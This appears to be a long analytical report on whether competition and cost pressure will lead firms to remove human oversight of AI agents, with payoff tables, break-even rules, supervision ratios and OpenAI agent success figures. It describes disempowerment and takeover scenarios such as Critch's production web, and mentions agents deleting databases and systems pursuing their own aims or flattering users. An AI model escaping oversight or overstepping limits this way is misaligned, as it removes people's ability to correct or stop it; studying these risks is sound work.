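How well a firm is organized seems to affect its results. The Pragmatic Engineer reports that organizations it describes as "unhealthy" had twice as many incidents, while healthy ones had half as many. However, well-run firms may have had fewer problems to begin with.

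### AI as manager, and firms with nothing to reform

If slow organizations are the obstacle, AI might help reorganize them. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, sees no reason why AI could not learn any human task, including managing other AIs. A company could pay people to record themselves at work and train a model on the recordings, which might capture some of the unwritten knowledge that the sceptics' argument relies on. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* questions the comparison with factories, because people moved to brainwork when machines replaced muscle, and it is unclear where they would move when machines replace brainwork as well.

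Narayanan and Kapoor answer that once every firm can delegate a decision to AI, delegating it gives none of them an advantage, so people compete on harder decisions. This explains why firms might still want human judgment, but only while people remain better than AI at some of those harder decisions.

Narayanan has firmer evidence on reliability. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time might complete the same 70% of tasks every time, so a firm could let it do those tasks unattended. Or it might have a 30% chance of failing at any task, so someone would have to check everything. Both agents get the same score on ordinary benchmarks. Narayanan's team measured consistency, along with whether agents cope with small changes, recognize their own failures and avoid irreversible damage. Over about 24 months of new models from three leading companies, accuracy rose dramatically, while reliability rose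 by only five or ten percentage points.

He concludes that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, doing high-stakes work, and running automatically. The controller that replaces a worn cutting tool can be trusted to run unsupervised because it does only one thing. His rule implies that a general AI agent doing high-stakes work needs a supervisor.

New firms could avoid reorganization, because a company that starts with AI agents has no old departments to merge and no staff to retrain. The history that sceptics cite suggests that this matters, since factories gained little from electricity until their owners redesigned them around it, and a new firm can start with the new design. Narayanan and Kapoor mention investors who buy accounting or dental practices to rebuild them around AI, and say it is too early to judge the results. New firms would still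 need customers' trust and would face the same laws and liability, which may slow them in medicine but slows them much less in routine office work.

### What would count against the view

In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their worldview is almost tautological to people who share it, and that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong. They also say that a new breakthrough should not count against their view, because they never predicted that capabilities would stall. *AI is not normal technology* points out that gradual early effects do not show that AI will keep following the path of past technologies, so a slow start cannot prove them right either.

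Evidence that could count against the case for slow change has to come from how organizations use AI in practice. The number of software releases might begin to rise almost as fast as the amount of code, with less human review per release and no increase in failures. New firms might take large shares of accounting or insurance within a few years while employing almost nobody to supervise their agents. Either result would suggest that the human bottleneck was temporary, as would a rise in reliability large enough for general-purpose agents to run high-stakes work alone.

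The guide also separates the economic argument from the safety argument and says a person could accept one without the other. Change could take decades and still end with nobody in charge. Narayanan and Kapoor regard cases of unsupervised agents deleting databases as exceptions that make the news because they are unusual. But a firm that stops reading its agents' work doesn't make the news until something breaks. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that nobody has good data on whether poorly supervised use in high-stakes work is increasing, and call this one of the most critical gaps in knowledge about AI.

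## The case that competition will remove human oversight without anyone choosing it

The third view, which concerns control more than speed, is that whole industries could end up running with no one able to check them, without anyone having decided that they should. A manager who stops reading an AI agent's work decides only for one firm, but many such decisions could add up. On this view, each firm gains by checking less while part of the risk falls on others, so oversight shrinks even though most of the people involved would prefer to keep it.

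### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest version of this case. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people deliberately control them, through means such as voting, strikes and boycotts, but more because institutions can't function without human work. Companies need staff and wage-earning customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate.

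AI that replaces human work would weaken both kinds of influence. Workers can't put pressure on a company by striking if it no longer employs any. Governments funded by oil revenue tend to be less accountable to their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of governments funded by taxes on AI profits. Companies that insisted on strict oversight would fall behind rivals that let AI systems decide, and might go out of business.

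Kulveit and colleagues think that relying on one institution to correct another could backfire. Companies that grow rich from automation can spend the money lobbying for looser rules. If the state taxes those companies and shares out the proceeds, people come to depend on a state that no longer needs them. In the worst case, even if no AI system seeks power, people permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and may not survive.

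The argument relies on historical analogies rather than measurements. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of American output has stayed near 60% for over a century, so the loss of economic leverage they fear had not appeared in that figure when they wrote.

### The production web

In 2021 Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, told a more concrete story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. It runs roughly as follows:

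1. Software companies sell AI assistants that recommend profitable decisions, and managers find that the software can run their staff directly.
2. Firms that don't use it fall behind, so firms in nearly every industry adopt it.
3. The most automated firms strike deals faster with one another than with anyone else. Those in materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it.
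4. Within a few years, software and robots replace almost all the workers, who leave with generous payoffs. Goods become cheap and plentiful.
5. The firms stop using banks, which are too slow for them, and regulators lose the payment records they would have audited. Courts see no harm to consumers, who are getting bargains.
6. When people finally agree that something is wrong, they depend on the firms too heavily to shut them down. The firms go on to use up farmland, drinking water and other things that people need to live.

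Critch then changes the details. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate themselves and regulators demand fuller reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract the firms. Those countries boom, and stricter ones either follow or lose importance. The ending stays the same because, under competitive pressure, if one firm or regulator holds back, others make up the difference. Critch concludes that fixing a single company or AI system would not be enough to prevent it.

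Critch offers no evidence of how likely each step in this scenario is. Readers of the post questioned why companies whose software obeys its owners would ruin those owners. Critch answered with an example of a board that meets regularly with its AI chief executive to correct its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board gives them up to keep pace with rivals, even though every board would prefer that all of them kept the meetings.

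### Two firms and a shared risk

An invented example shows how that can happen. Two firms use AI agents to process payments, and each employs people to check them. With the checks in place, each firm spends $4 million a year on them and makes a profit of $10 million. Without them, a firm's agents would cause an average of $6 million of damage a year. Half of that would fall on the firm itself and half on its rival, because customers would lose trust in both firms and both pay into the same insurance pool.

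| Annual profit, $ million | B keeps oversight | B drops oversight |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps oversight | A 10, B 10 | A 7, B 11 |
| A drops oversight | A 11, B 7 | A 8, B 8 |

A earns $11 million instead of $10 million by dropping its checks if B keeps its own, and $8 million instead of $7 million if B drops them too. B faces the same payoffs, so each firm gains $1 million by dropping oversight, whatever the other does. Both end up earning $8 million when they could have earned $10 million by keeping their checks, although neither misjudged the risk. The cause is an externality, a cost that a firm imposes on others without paying for it.

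Suppose each firm's share of the damage it causes rises from a half to three quarters, or $4.5 million, and nothing else changes. A firm that dropped its checks would save $4 million and lose $4.5 million, so it keeps them whatever its rival does. The result reverses at a share of two thirds, where the firm's own loss equals its saving.

Adding firms has the opposite effect. If ten firms split all damage equally, each pays for a tenth of what it causes. Each would then drop a check that costs $4 million a year even if this caused $39 million of damage a year, because it would bear only $3.9 million of that damage. If all ten did this, each would be $35 million a year worse off than if all had kept their checks. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of a race to build human-level AI, describes a similar "suicide region" in which firms deploy early despite an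 expected loss. Even a competitor that counts its own ruin leaves out its rival's, so with two competitors the total loss is double what each considers.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) applies the same logic to layoffs. A firm that replaces workers with AI keeps the whole saving, but the workers' lost spending hurts every firm in the market. With N firms, each bears only 1/N of the loss it causes. A monopolist bears all of it and so doesn't automate too much, but the excess grows with the number of competitors. In the model, voluntary agreements fail because each firm gains by breaking them, but a tax equal to the loss a firm causes its competitors works. In the payments example, this tax would be $3 million a year for a firm without checks. The paper supports the reasoning, but it concerns lost customers rather than lost oversight, so it doesn't show that damage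 from unchecked AI spreads in this way.

The example also depends on who is harmed. If the half of the harm that fell on the rival fell on the public instead, both firms would earn $11 million without oversight and neither would want to restore it. The harm would still be an externality, but the firms would no longer be stuck in a situation they dislike.

### Whether the damage comes back to the firm

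Customers, insurers and courts can make a firm pay for its failures, which raises its share of the damage. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models competing firms that use one provider's AI model and pay for their own accidents. Competition generally leads these firms to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from rivals. This is the reverse of the race in the table. But the provider may spend too little, because it doesn't receive the full benefit of making its model safer. The paper leaves out catastrophic risks.

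The essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute makes a similar distinction between industries. Markets can reward safety in aviation, where it is clear who caused the harm and who is liable. The essay gives social media as a counterexample. The argument that competition will remove oversight is therefore weakest for errors like a wrong payment, which a customer can trace within days. It is stronger for harm that builds up slowly across many firms, or that would cost more than any one firm could pay.

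Kulveit and colleagues reply that rules requiring oversight create an incentive to evade them, because the more profit a company loses by complying, the more it gains by delegating to AI anyway. They regard such rules mostly as stopgaps, though possibly useful ones. Which version of the example applies depends largely on a separate question, how well liability works in practice.

People may also not respond to risk as the arithmetic implies. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option moved a player 1.5 steps instead of one and paid more immediately, but it raised that player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% had no detectable effect on how often players chose the unsafe option.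 They chose it more often after their opponent had, and also tended to choose it more when they were behind. These last two patterns come from exploratory analysis, and firms, unlike participants, have accountants and insurers. Still, the experiment gives reason to doubt that making firms bear a larger share of the damage would always restore caution.

Another objection is that the table counts oversight only as a cost. If the checkers caught errors that would otherwise lose a firm $5 million a year in sales, the firm would lose money by dismissing the checkers even if it paid for none of the other damage. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to be the usual case. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI eventually to make better and faster decisions than people about investment and supply, at which point human intervention would lower output. Both could be right at different times, depending on each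 firm's costs.

### Whether rivals can agree to hold back

Real firms face this choice repeatedly, which gives them a way to avoid this outcome. If A promises to keep its checks for as long as B does, B gains $1 million in the first year by dropping its own, but loses $2 million in every later year, compared with keeping them. Patient firms would therefore keep their checks.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study this possibility for the speed of AI development. Two firms that care only about profit choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a fixed rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is moderate, either racing or restraint can last, and when it is high, only restraint does. By analogy, competition might remove human oversight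 where the shared danger is modest but leave it in place where the danger is grave, provided that firms can tell the difference.

Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their actions. Fudenberg and Koh show this for AI capabilities that a firm keeps secret until release, and faking oversight may be even easier than hiding a capability. A rival can see a firm's prices but not whether anyone reads its agents' logs. If A needed five years to discover that B had dropped its checks, B would gain $5 million before losing anything.

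### Owners, leaders and voters

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson of Forethought objects that people could still own companies and set their goals even if machines did all the work. An owner could let AI systems run a business without any oversight and still collect the profits, and Davidson sees no competitive reason for the systems to end up owning the business. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could also coordinate, with help from honest AI advisers that warned them of trouble. He thinks a small group gaining extreme power, or badly misaligned AI causing a catastrophe, is about ten times more likely than everyone losing control to AI that does what people want. He adds that handing decisions to such an AI might be an improvement.

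Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its initial wealth. Kulveit has also compared future owners to the British king, who has little say in how officials spend the taxes they collect in his name. Both examples show that people can legally own something without really controlling it. But English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, rather than gradually and without conflict.

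Davidson also finds the argument most convincing if about 20 leading AI companies, spread across several rival blocs, sell systems that mostly follow instructions but sometimes pursue aims of their own. Many users would prefer systems that flatter them to ones that warn them. Agreement is much harder among 20 companies than between two, so the number of competitors matters in his version as it does in the payments example.

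Voters and organized workers don't appear in the payments example either. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for describing feedback that makes the problem worse but none that holds it back, as if societies would slide into disaster without serious opposition. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes companies run by AI, points out that people would keep the power to vote and regulate. Kulveit and colleagues answer that AI companies would use their wealth to influence those votes and rules. That influence might weaken resistance, but it wouldn't necessarily defeat it.

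### Checking less often and losing the power to stop

The two-firm example explains why firms might check their agents' work less, but not why they would lose the ability to stop the agents, because an off switch costs almost nothing to keep. A firm that reviews one payment in a hundred instead of every payment has cut its checking by 99%, but it can still halt its agents the same afternoon.

That ability can also disappear if staff lose the skill to judge the work or take it over, or if other firms come to depend on a system that never pauses. In the invented gear plant, the control room can stop a line for a week at little cost if customers hold a month's stock. If those customers are automated too and hold two hours' stock, the same stop halts their factories by the afternoon, so the switch still works but is too expensive to use. In Critch's version with automated banks, governments could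 shut down the production web only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who relied on them.

Human oversight could also disappear without any firm dismissing a supervisor. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models an industry in which some firms employ only people and others use only machines. As AI gradually improves, machine production can become cheaper, and the human firms may then disappear all at once. No firm with human workers would be left to take over if the machine-run firms had to stop.

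Figures showing that people approve fewer actions or read less code are therefore weak evidence for the most pessimistic view. A better measure would be how long a firm or a whole industry could keep serving its customers with its agents switched off.

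## When it pays a firm to remove the last human supervisor

In the payments example, each firm knew what its checks cost and how much damage they prevented. Real firms have to estimate both, and the three views imply different results. People who expect rapid automation think a human check will soon cost more than the errors it catches. Sceptics think errors will stay frequent and expensive enough to justify paying a supervisor. The most pessimistic think firms will calculate their own costs and losses correctly but ignore the losses that others could suffer.

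### The break-even rule

A check is worth keeping if it costs less than the losses it prevents. Let c be the cost of checking one piece of work, including any delay while the work waits. Let p be the chance that the work contains a serious error, d the share of such errors that the check catches, and L the loss from an error that gets through. The firm should keep the check when

c < p × d × L

Suppose an AI agent makes an error in 2% of payments, and a clerk who reviews them catches 60% of the errors. If an error costs $1,000, the review saves an average of 0.02 × 0.6 × $1,000, or $12 per payment. If an error costs $100,000, the review saves $1,200. A $50 review therefore pays for itself only when an error costs more than about $4,170.

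As the agent makes fewer errors, the value of the review falls proportionally, as the table shows for a clerk who still catches 60% of errors.

| Chance of error (p) | Review is worth, if an error costs $1,000 | If it costs $100,000 | If it costs $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $12 | $1,200 | $120,000 |
| 0.2% | $1.20 | $120 | $12,000 |
| 0.02% | $0.12 | $12 | $1,200 |

Even a hundredfold improvement in the agent doesn't justify dropping a $50 review where an error costs $10 million. But delay can change the answer by raising the cost of review, c. If the review holds up a software release for eight hours and each hour costs the firm $100, c is $850 rather than $50.

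American courts have used a similar rule since *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, in which Hand (1947) wrote that an owner is liable if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm it would do. The case concerned a barge, the *Anna C*, which broke from her moorings in New York harbour in January 1944, struck a tanker and sank. Her attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. Hand held that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, but left open whether anyone had to be there at night.

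Hand's rule omits d, but his reasoning about the damage includes it, because he treated an attendant as worth paying for only where one could have changed the outcome. He did not blame the attendant's absence for the breakaway, because the men handling the mooring lines would have ignored an attendant's protest. He did blame it for the sinking, because an attendant would have found the leak and called nearby tugs, which had pumps.

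The statistician W. Edwards Deming proposed a version of the break-even rule for factories in 1986. *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (Baudin, 2017) explains that Deming advised inspecting every part if the share of defective parts exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a defective one, and otherwise inspecting none. This version assumes a perfect inspector, so d equals 1. Papadakis examined several manufacturing cases and found that practice followed Deming's rule. Deming hoped that factories would improve until they could stop inspecting every part, but in several of these cases they never did.

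### Which checks go first

All-or-nothing inspection makes sense when every part looks alike, but the clerk can see which payments are large. Suppose an error would cost $1,000 in each of 950 payments and $100,000 in each of another 50. Reviewing all 1,000 costs $50,000 and prevents $71,400 of losses, a net gain of $21,400. Reviewing only the 50 large ones costs $2,500 and prevents $60,000 of losses, a net gain of $57,500, so the firm should drop the other 95% of its reviews.

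*The Stochastic Gap* (2026) gives a cost formula for this choice when the work is done by AI agents. The total is the cost of each decision the agent passes to a person, plus a penalty for each error in the decisions it makes alone. Letting the agent decide more cases saves staff time but increases the expected penalty. A firm can look for the share of cases that gives the lowest total, which may be neither all nor none.

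Firms can also reduce supervision by letting AI carry out several steps in a row and having a person check only the final output. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models this with a three-step example in which AI succeeds 95%, 30% and 90% of the time. If the firm considers each step separately, it minimizes the worker's time by having them do the first two by hand and check the AI's work on the third. This takes 35.4 units of time. If AI attempts all three steps, and the worker checks the end result and orders a new attempt whenever it is wrong, the worker spends 15.6 units. The AI gets all three steps right only about one time in four, but each check takes 4 units.

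This result depends on the generous assumptions that the worker always recognizes a failure and that a failed attempt wastes only the time spent checking it. Those assumptions suit a draft report much better than a payment, which may reach the wrong account before anyone checks it. The model also requires a person to check the end of every chain, so it explains why a firm would remove the checks in the middle but not whether the firm would remove the last one.

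The type of work also matters. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that an AI tool pays for itself even with full review if checking the work costs much less than doing it, as when software copies fields from a form. If checking costs nearly as much as making the decision, as in work that needs judgement, full review cancels out the saving. Firms therefore have the strongest reason to skip review in work that needs judgement, where a reviewer may be most useful.

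Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect this kind of work to grow because AI gets cheaper faster than human review does. The first popular AI products generated text, images and short pieces of code, which a user could judge in seconds. As agents take on longer tasks, more of the work becomes cheap to automate but too expensive to check, and a firm can gain by using it unchecked. Catalini and colleagues also warn that automating junior jobs removes the training that produces expert reviewers, which would raise c and lower d. They argue from theory and do not measure how fast either is happening.

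A review can lose value if the reviewer becomes less attentive. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites research in which people engaged more with checking AI output when it took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious. A clerk who rarely finds an error may start to skim. If there is a 2% chance of an error that costs $10,000, and the clerk catches 60% of errors, the review is worth $120. If skimming means the clerk catches only 20%, the review is worth $40, which is less than its $50 cost, and a manager comparing the two would be right to abolish it. But the manager might do better to make the review easier, which could lower its cost and help the clerk catch as many errors as before.

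### How many machines one person can supervise

Spreading one supervisor over more machines reduces the cost of oversight per machine. Researchers on human-robot teams call the number of robots one person can operate effectively "fan-out". In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich estimate it by adding the time a robot can work acceptably without attention to the time the operator must then spend on it, and dividing the total by the time the operator spends.

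If a machine runs alone for 45 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of help, it takes up a tenth of a person's time. One person could therefore supervise ten such machines if they needed help in perfect rotation, but real machines don't. If the running and help times vary at random, a standard queueing calculation gives an average wait of about 10 minutes before help begins. With seven machines, the average wait is about 5 minutes and the supervisor is busy a little under two thirds of the time. Seven is therefore more realistic, but even that is too many if a machine can do serious damage while it waits.

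People also need time to understand each new problem. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood divided the time a robot needs from its operator into four parts: choosing which robot to help, recalling what it was doing, working out a solution and giving the command. They expected the total to rise with the number of robots, because the operator has more robots to track and more situations to switch between. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that performance in Olsen and Wood's simulated search task levelled off at about eight robots, but it also found some tasks with no such plateau.

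Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, found that counting waiting time lowered the predicted capacity of drone operators by up to 67%. Most of the delay came from operators losing track of the situation. When operators handled only exceptions, capacity still fell by 36%, which would reduce the ten machines in the example to about six. Simulations by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo also suggest that operators may do better below their maximum load.

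But fan-out depends heavily on the task. Olsen and Wood point out that a person can drive only one car at a time because driving needs constant attention, whereas a factory robot may run for days or months after a day of setup.

Driverless taxis have moved far from one driver per car. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of February 17, 2026, the company had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars. The fleet provided more than 400,000 rides a week, or at least 34 rides for every hour an agent was on duty.

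That ratio includes cars that were not on the road. Waymo's remote staff respond to requests for help from a car's driving system, which can reject their advice, and they do not watch the cars continuously. So one person per 43 cars is enough to handle the exceptions that the cars detect, but it doesn't follow that one person could monitor 43 cars and notice a mistake that the cars had missed.

Outsiders can't calculate how much further the ratio could rise. Waymo and six other companies answered questions from US Senator Edward Markey, but none disclosed how often remote staff step in, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Regulation can hold the ratio down. The website Human Progress reports that China long required about one remote operator for every three cars but has since relaxed the rule.

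### The post that has to be staffed all week

A firm can gradually cut its supervisors from ten per shift to one as its machines need less help, but it can't go below one and still have someone present at all times. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one post around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about five once the firm allows for holidays and illness.

Keeping one supervisor on duty around the clock at $50 an hour costs about $438,000 a year, however rare exceptions become. That works out to $438 per exception if there are 1,000 a year, and $43,800 if there are ten. The post therefore looks more wasteful as the machines improve, even though its purpose may be to deal with a single emergency.

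The break-even rule applies to the post as a whole. If the supervisor would prevent 60% of emergencies and each costs $1 million, the post pays for itself only if the plant would otherwise have at least 0.73 emergencies a year, or about three every four years. If each emergency costs $50 million, one about every 68 years is enough to justify the post.

Firms have options between paying five salaries and paying none. A remote centre that covers 20 plants with one post would cost each plant about $22,000 a year. This works if emergencies come one at a time, but a faulty software update or a regional power cut could hit all 20 plants at once, when one person would help least. A plant could instead keep someone on call at home, which helps if the machines stop safely and wait, but not if the damage is done within the first minute. Or the firm could staff the post only during the most dangerous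 hours, much as Hand required an attendant during daylight.

A firm may therefore remove the last supervisor from each site well before it removes the last one in the company. Counting empty control rooms would overstate how much work runs with no one able to intervene.

### Bottlenecks and weak links

The work that remains with people also limits how much a firm gains from automating everything else. If coding takes 30% of a software project and becomes instant, the project still takes at least 70% as long as before. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Making coding ten times faster would cut the project to 73% of its original length, so the firm would get most of the benefit well before coding became instant.

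A similar limit may apply to whole economies. Dutt's *How to AI?* summarizes simulations by the economists Jones and Tonetti in which AI makes most tasks extremely productive, but the shrinking set of tasks that still need people limits total output, so economic growth rises only modestly above its trend for quite a while.

As machines speed up everything else, human review takes up a growing share of both time and cost, which gives firms more reason to cut it. Imas argues in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that bringing AI into an existing organization is costly, so a firm is more likely to pay for it if the AI can take over a whole job than if it can do only some of the tasks.

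*Workflows and Automation* gives another reason why automating the final tasks may be worth more. People often get better at one task by doing related ones. A supervisor who still processes some payments, for example, may spot a bad one more easily. Automating the first few tasks in a group of related tasks adds little output, because workers keep doing some of them by hand to stay good at the rest. Once machines can do the whole group, the firm no longer needs that practice and gains much more.

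Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, supports keeping people in some roles. In the model, a process fails if any one step fails, as the economist David Autor explains in a passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022). The chance that the process succeeds is therefore the product of the chances at each step. If each of ten steps succeeds 99% of the time, the whole process succeeds only about 90% of the time.

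More reliable machines can make it more valuable to do the remaining human step well. Suppose machines do nine steps and a person does the tenth correctly 80% of the time. If each machine step is 95% reliable, raising the person's reliability to 90% increases the whole process's success rate by 6.3 percentage points. If each machine step is 99% reliable, the same improvement adds 9.1 points, because machine errors ruin fewer of the runs that the person gets right.

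This argument supports keeping people who perform an essential step, such as deciding what a customer needs. It doesn't apply in the same way to people who only check machines. When the nine machine steps improve from 95% to 99%, the chance that at least one fails drops from 37% to 9%, so a supervisor has far fewer errors to catch. The supervisor becomes more valuable only if L rises faster than p falls, perhaps because the firm trusts the improved system with much larger payments.

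*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) extends Kremer's model to a worker with a fixed amount of time. When machines take over some tasks, the worker spends more time on the others and does them better, so partial automation can raise workers' income. But each decision to automate affects the return on the next, so a firm may have to automate several tasks together, even if the machines improve smoothly.

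There is fairly good evidence that the steps AI does cluster together. Demirer and colleagues compared records of AI use with the order of steps in business processes, and found that AI does consecutive steps far more often than expected by chance. Among similar steps, AI was also more likely to do those next to other steps it did. In their model, small improvements in AI may change little until it is reliable enough to do a longer chain of steps, and then the firm reorganizes abruptly. Firms could therefore remove the checks between those steps in batches, after years of little change.

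### Clean records and rare disasters

A firm can measure p for common errors by counting them, but it must count separately for each kind of work because agents' success rates vary greatly from task to task. Measuring p for rare disasters is much harder, because the firm may never have had one.

A clean record doesn't prove that the chance of failure is zero. Baudin recommends Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance that the next run fails after n clean runs at 1 in n + 2. After 1,000 clean runs, that is about 0.1%. If a failure would cost $10 million and a reviewer would catch 60% of failures, a review is worth about $6,000 a run. The firm would need about 120,000 clean runs to justify dropping a $50 review. At 100 runs a day, this would take more than three years, and the count should arguably start again whenever the firm installs a new AI model.

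The formula treats every possible failure rate as equally likely at the start. A firm with good evidence from similar systems could reasonably start from a lower estimate and need fewer runs. But it would then be assuming that those systems are similar enough to its own, which is also hard to test for a failure that hasn't happened.

L is no easier to estimate. Baudin notes that the largest cost of a defective product is often damage to the company's reputation, which is hard to quantify. A firm's own estimate also leaves out harm to others, although *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) finds that this does not necessarily lead owners to buy too little verification.

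These uncertainties multiply. If the chance of disaster is between one in a million and one in 10,000, and the loss is between $1 million and $100 million, a review that catches 60% of disasters is worth between 60 cents and $6,000. Two managers with the same records could reasonably disagree about whether a $50 review is worthwhile.

Underestimating an AI's error rate loses much more time than overestimating it. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) models a worker who chooses how long to check an AI's output. In its main example, a worker who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes of checking per task, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the extra errors are counted. A worker in the same example who thinks errors are ten times more common than they are loses only about 7 minutes. These figures apply when the stakes are high enough to justify careful checking. Even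 then, a manager sees the 12 minutes saved immediately, while the cost of the missed errors may appear months later in another department's budget.

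## How much software work AI agents finish without human help

A firm deciding whether human checks are still worth their cost has to estimate how often its AI agents fail. For software work, the most detailed public estimates come from the companies that build the agents. Their staff have the newest models and use them heavily, so they probably get better results than most other firms would. These companies also sell the agents, so they benefit from reporting impressive figures.

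### The tasks OpenAI's researchers hand over

OpenAI published reports on September 6 and November 18, 2026, about the use of agents in its own research organization. The November report estimates how many tasks agents finished without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results. The hours in those results are estimates of how long a person would have needed.

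| Task given to an agent | Period in 2026 | Finished without intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four human hours | March | 23% |
| Two to four human hours | October | 46% |
| Four to eight human hours | March | 13% |
| Four to eight human hours | October | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | August 1 to October 18 | 79% |
| Writing code to run finished models and serve them to users | August 1 to October 18 | 25% |

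The 54% of two- to four-hour tasks that agents didn't finish alone in October may not all have failed, because an agent can still succeed after a person steps in. This seems to be common on longer tasks. OpenAI's September report found that more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. That figure doesn't show how much human time the tasks took, since a one-line hint and an hour of debugging would both count as interventions.

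In these figures, the kind of task matters more than its length. An agent monitoring a training run repeatedly reads the same kinds of measurements and raises an alarm if something looks wrong. Code that serves a model to users has to be fast and correct on particular hardware under heavy load, and one bad assumption can make all of it fail. This contrast probably explains much of the difference between 79% and 25%, though OpenAI's researchers may also give agents easier problems in one area than in the other.

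Neither rate is close to what a firm would need to stop checking. The $50 review in the payments example catches 60% of errors. If agents fail at 21% of monitoring tasks, the review pays for itself when an undetected failure costs more than about $400. If they fail at 75% of serving tasks, the threshold is about $110. This assumes that nobody would notice the failure without the review. Many failures are obvious, such as a program that won't start, and waste only the time and computing used in the attempt.

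### Who picks the tasks, and what grades them

An agent's success rate on delegated tasks can double even if the agent doesn't improve, because researchers choose which tasks to delegate. Suppose every task would take a person three hours, and an agent finishes 60% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. If 26 of every 100 delegated tasks are easy, the agent finishes 23%. If researchers learn which tasks suit the agent and start delegating 72 easy ones in every 100, it finishes 46%.

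The rise since March could therefore come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks for agents, and OpenAI cautioned that they may have changed what they assigned. Such changes could also hide some of the improvement, if people hand over harder problems as they come to trust agents. OpenAI said in September that its researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks than before. Sorting tasks by length removes part of this problem, but two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

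The way tasks were graded adds another uncertainty. For the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks between January and July, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This probably excludes many open-ended tasks, such as choosing a promising experiment, at which agents have done badly elsewhere. The success rates are therefore better evidence about well-defined work than about research as a whole.

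A classifier can also count a convincing failure as a success. If agents finished 40% of their tasks and the classifier counted one in ten failures as successes, the measured rate would be 46%. A constant error rate would distort the measured success rate more than its change over time. OpenAI used an updated method to compare March with October, so the September and November success rates don't form a single series.

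Some of OpenAI's evidence doesn't depend on a classifier. Researchers now ask for help less often in one of its main internal technical support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where those questions have gone. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments saw attendance fall, and one team stopped holding them. Those researchers would presumably have gone back to their colleagues if agents gave useless answers.

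But high-level planning made up only a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents wrote between January and August. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) recounts that researchers interviewed for the November report criticized the agents' judgment and complained of "AI slop". The researchers said that the ideas they discussed behind the model GPT-6 Astra came from people. But they also said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

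### Hours of running time

OpenAI's most quoted figure, 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in mid-August 2026, measures how long agents run, not what they finish. OpenAI adds up the running time of all agents, including those that other agents start, and divides by eight hours. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that 3.1 agent-workdays means 24.8 hours of combined running time, which several agents can accumulate by running at the same time.

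Suppose a researcher starts three agents on the same bug, lets each run for eight hours and keeps one of the three repairs. That counts as three agent-workdays. A better agent might make the same repair in 20 minutes, or about 0.04 agent-workdays. Switching to the faster agent would help the researcher but lower the count of agent-workdays.

The Rundown AI reports that researchers averaged 5.7 agent-workdays a day each in October, and more than two thirds had average daily peaks of at least four agents running at once. These figures suggest nobody watches every step, since one person can hardly follow four agents in real time. They don't measure how often the agents produced anything useful.

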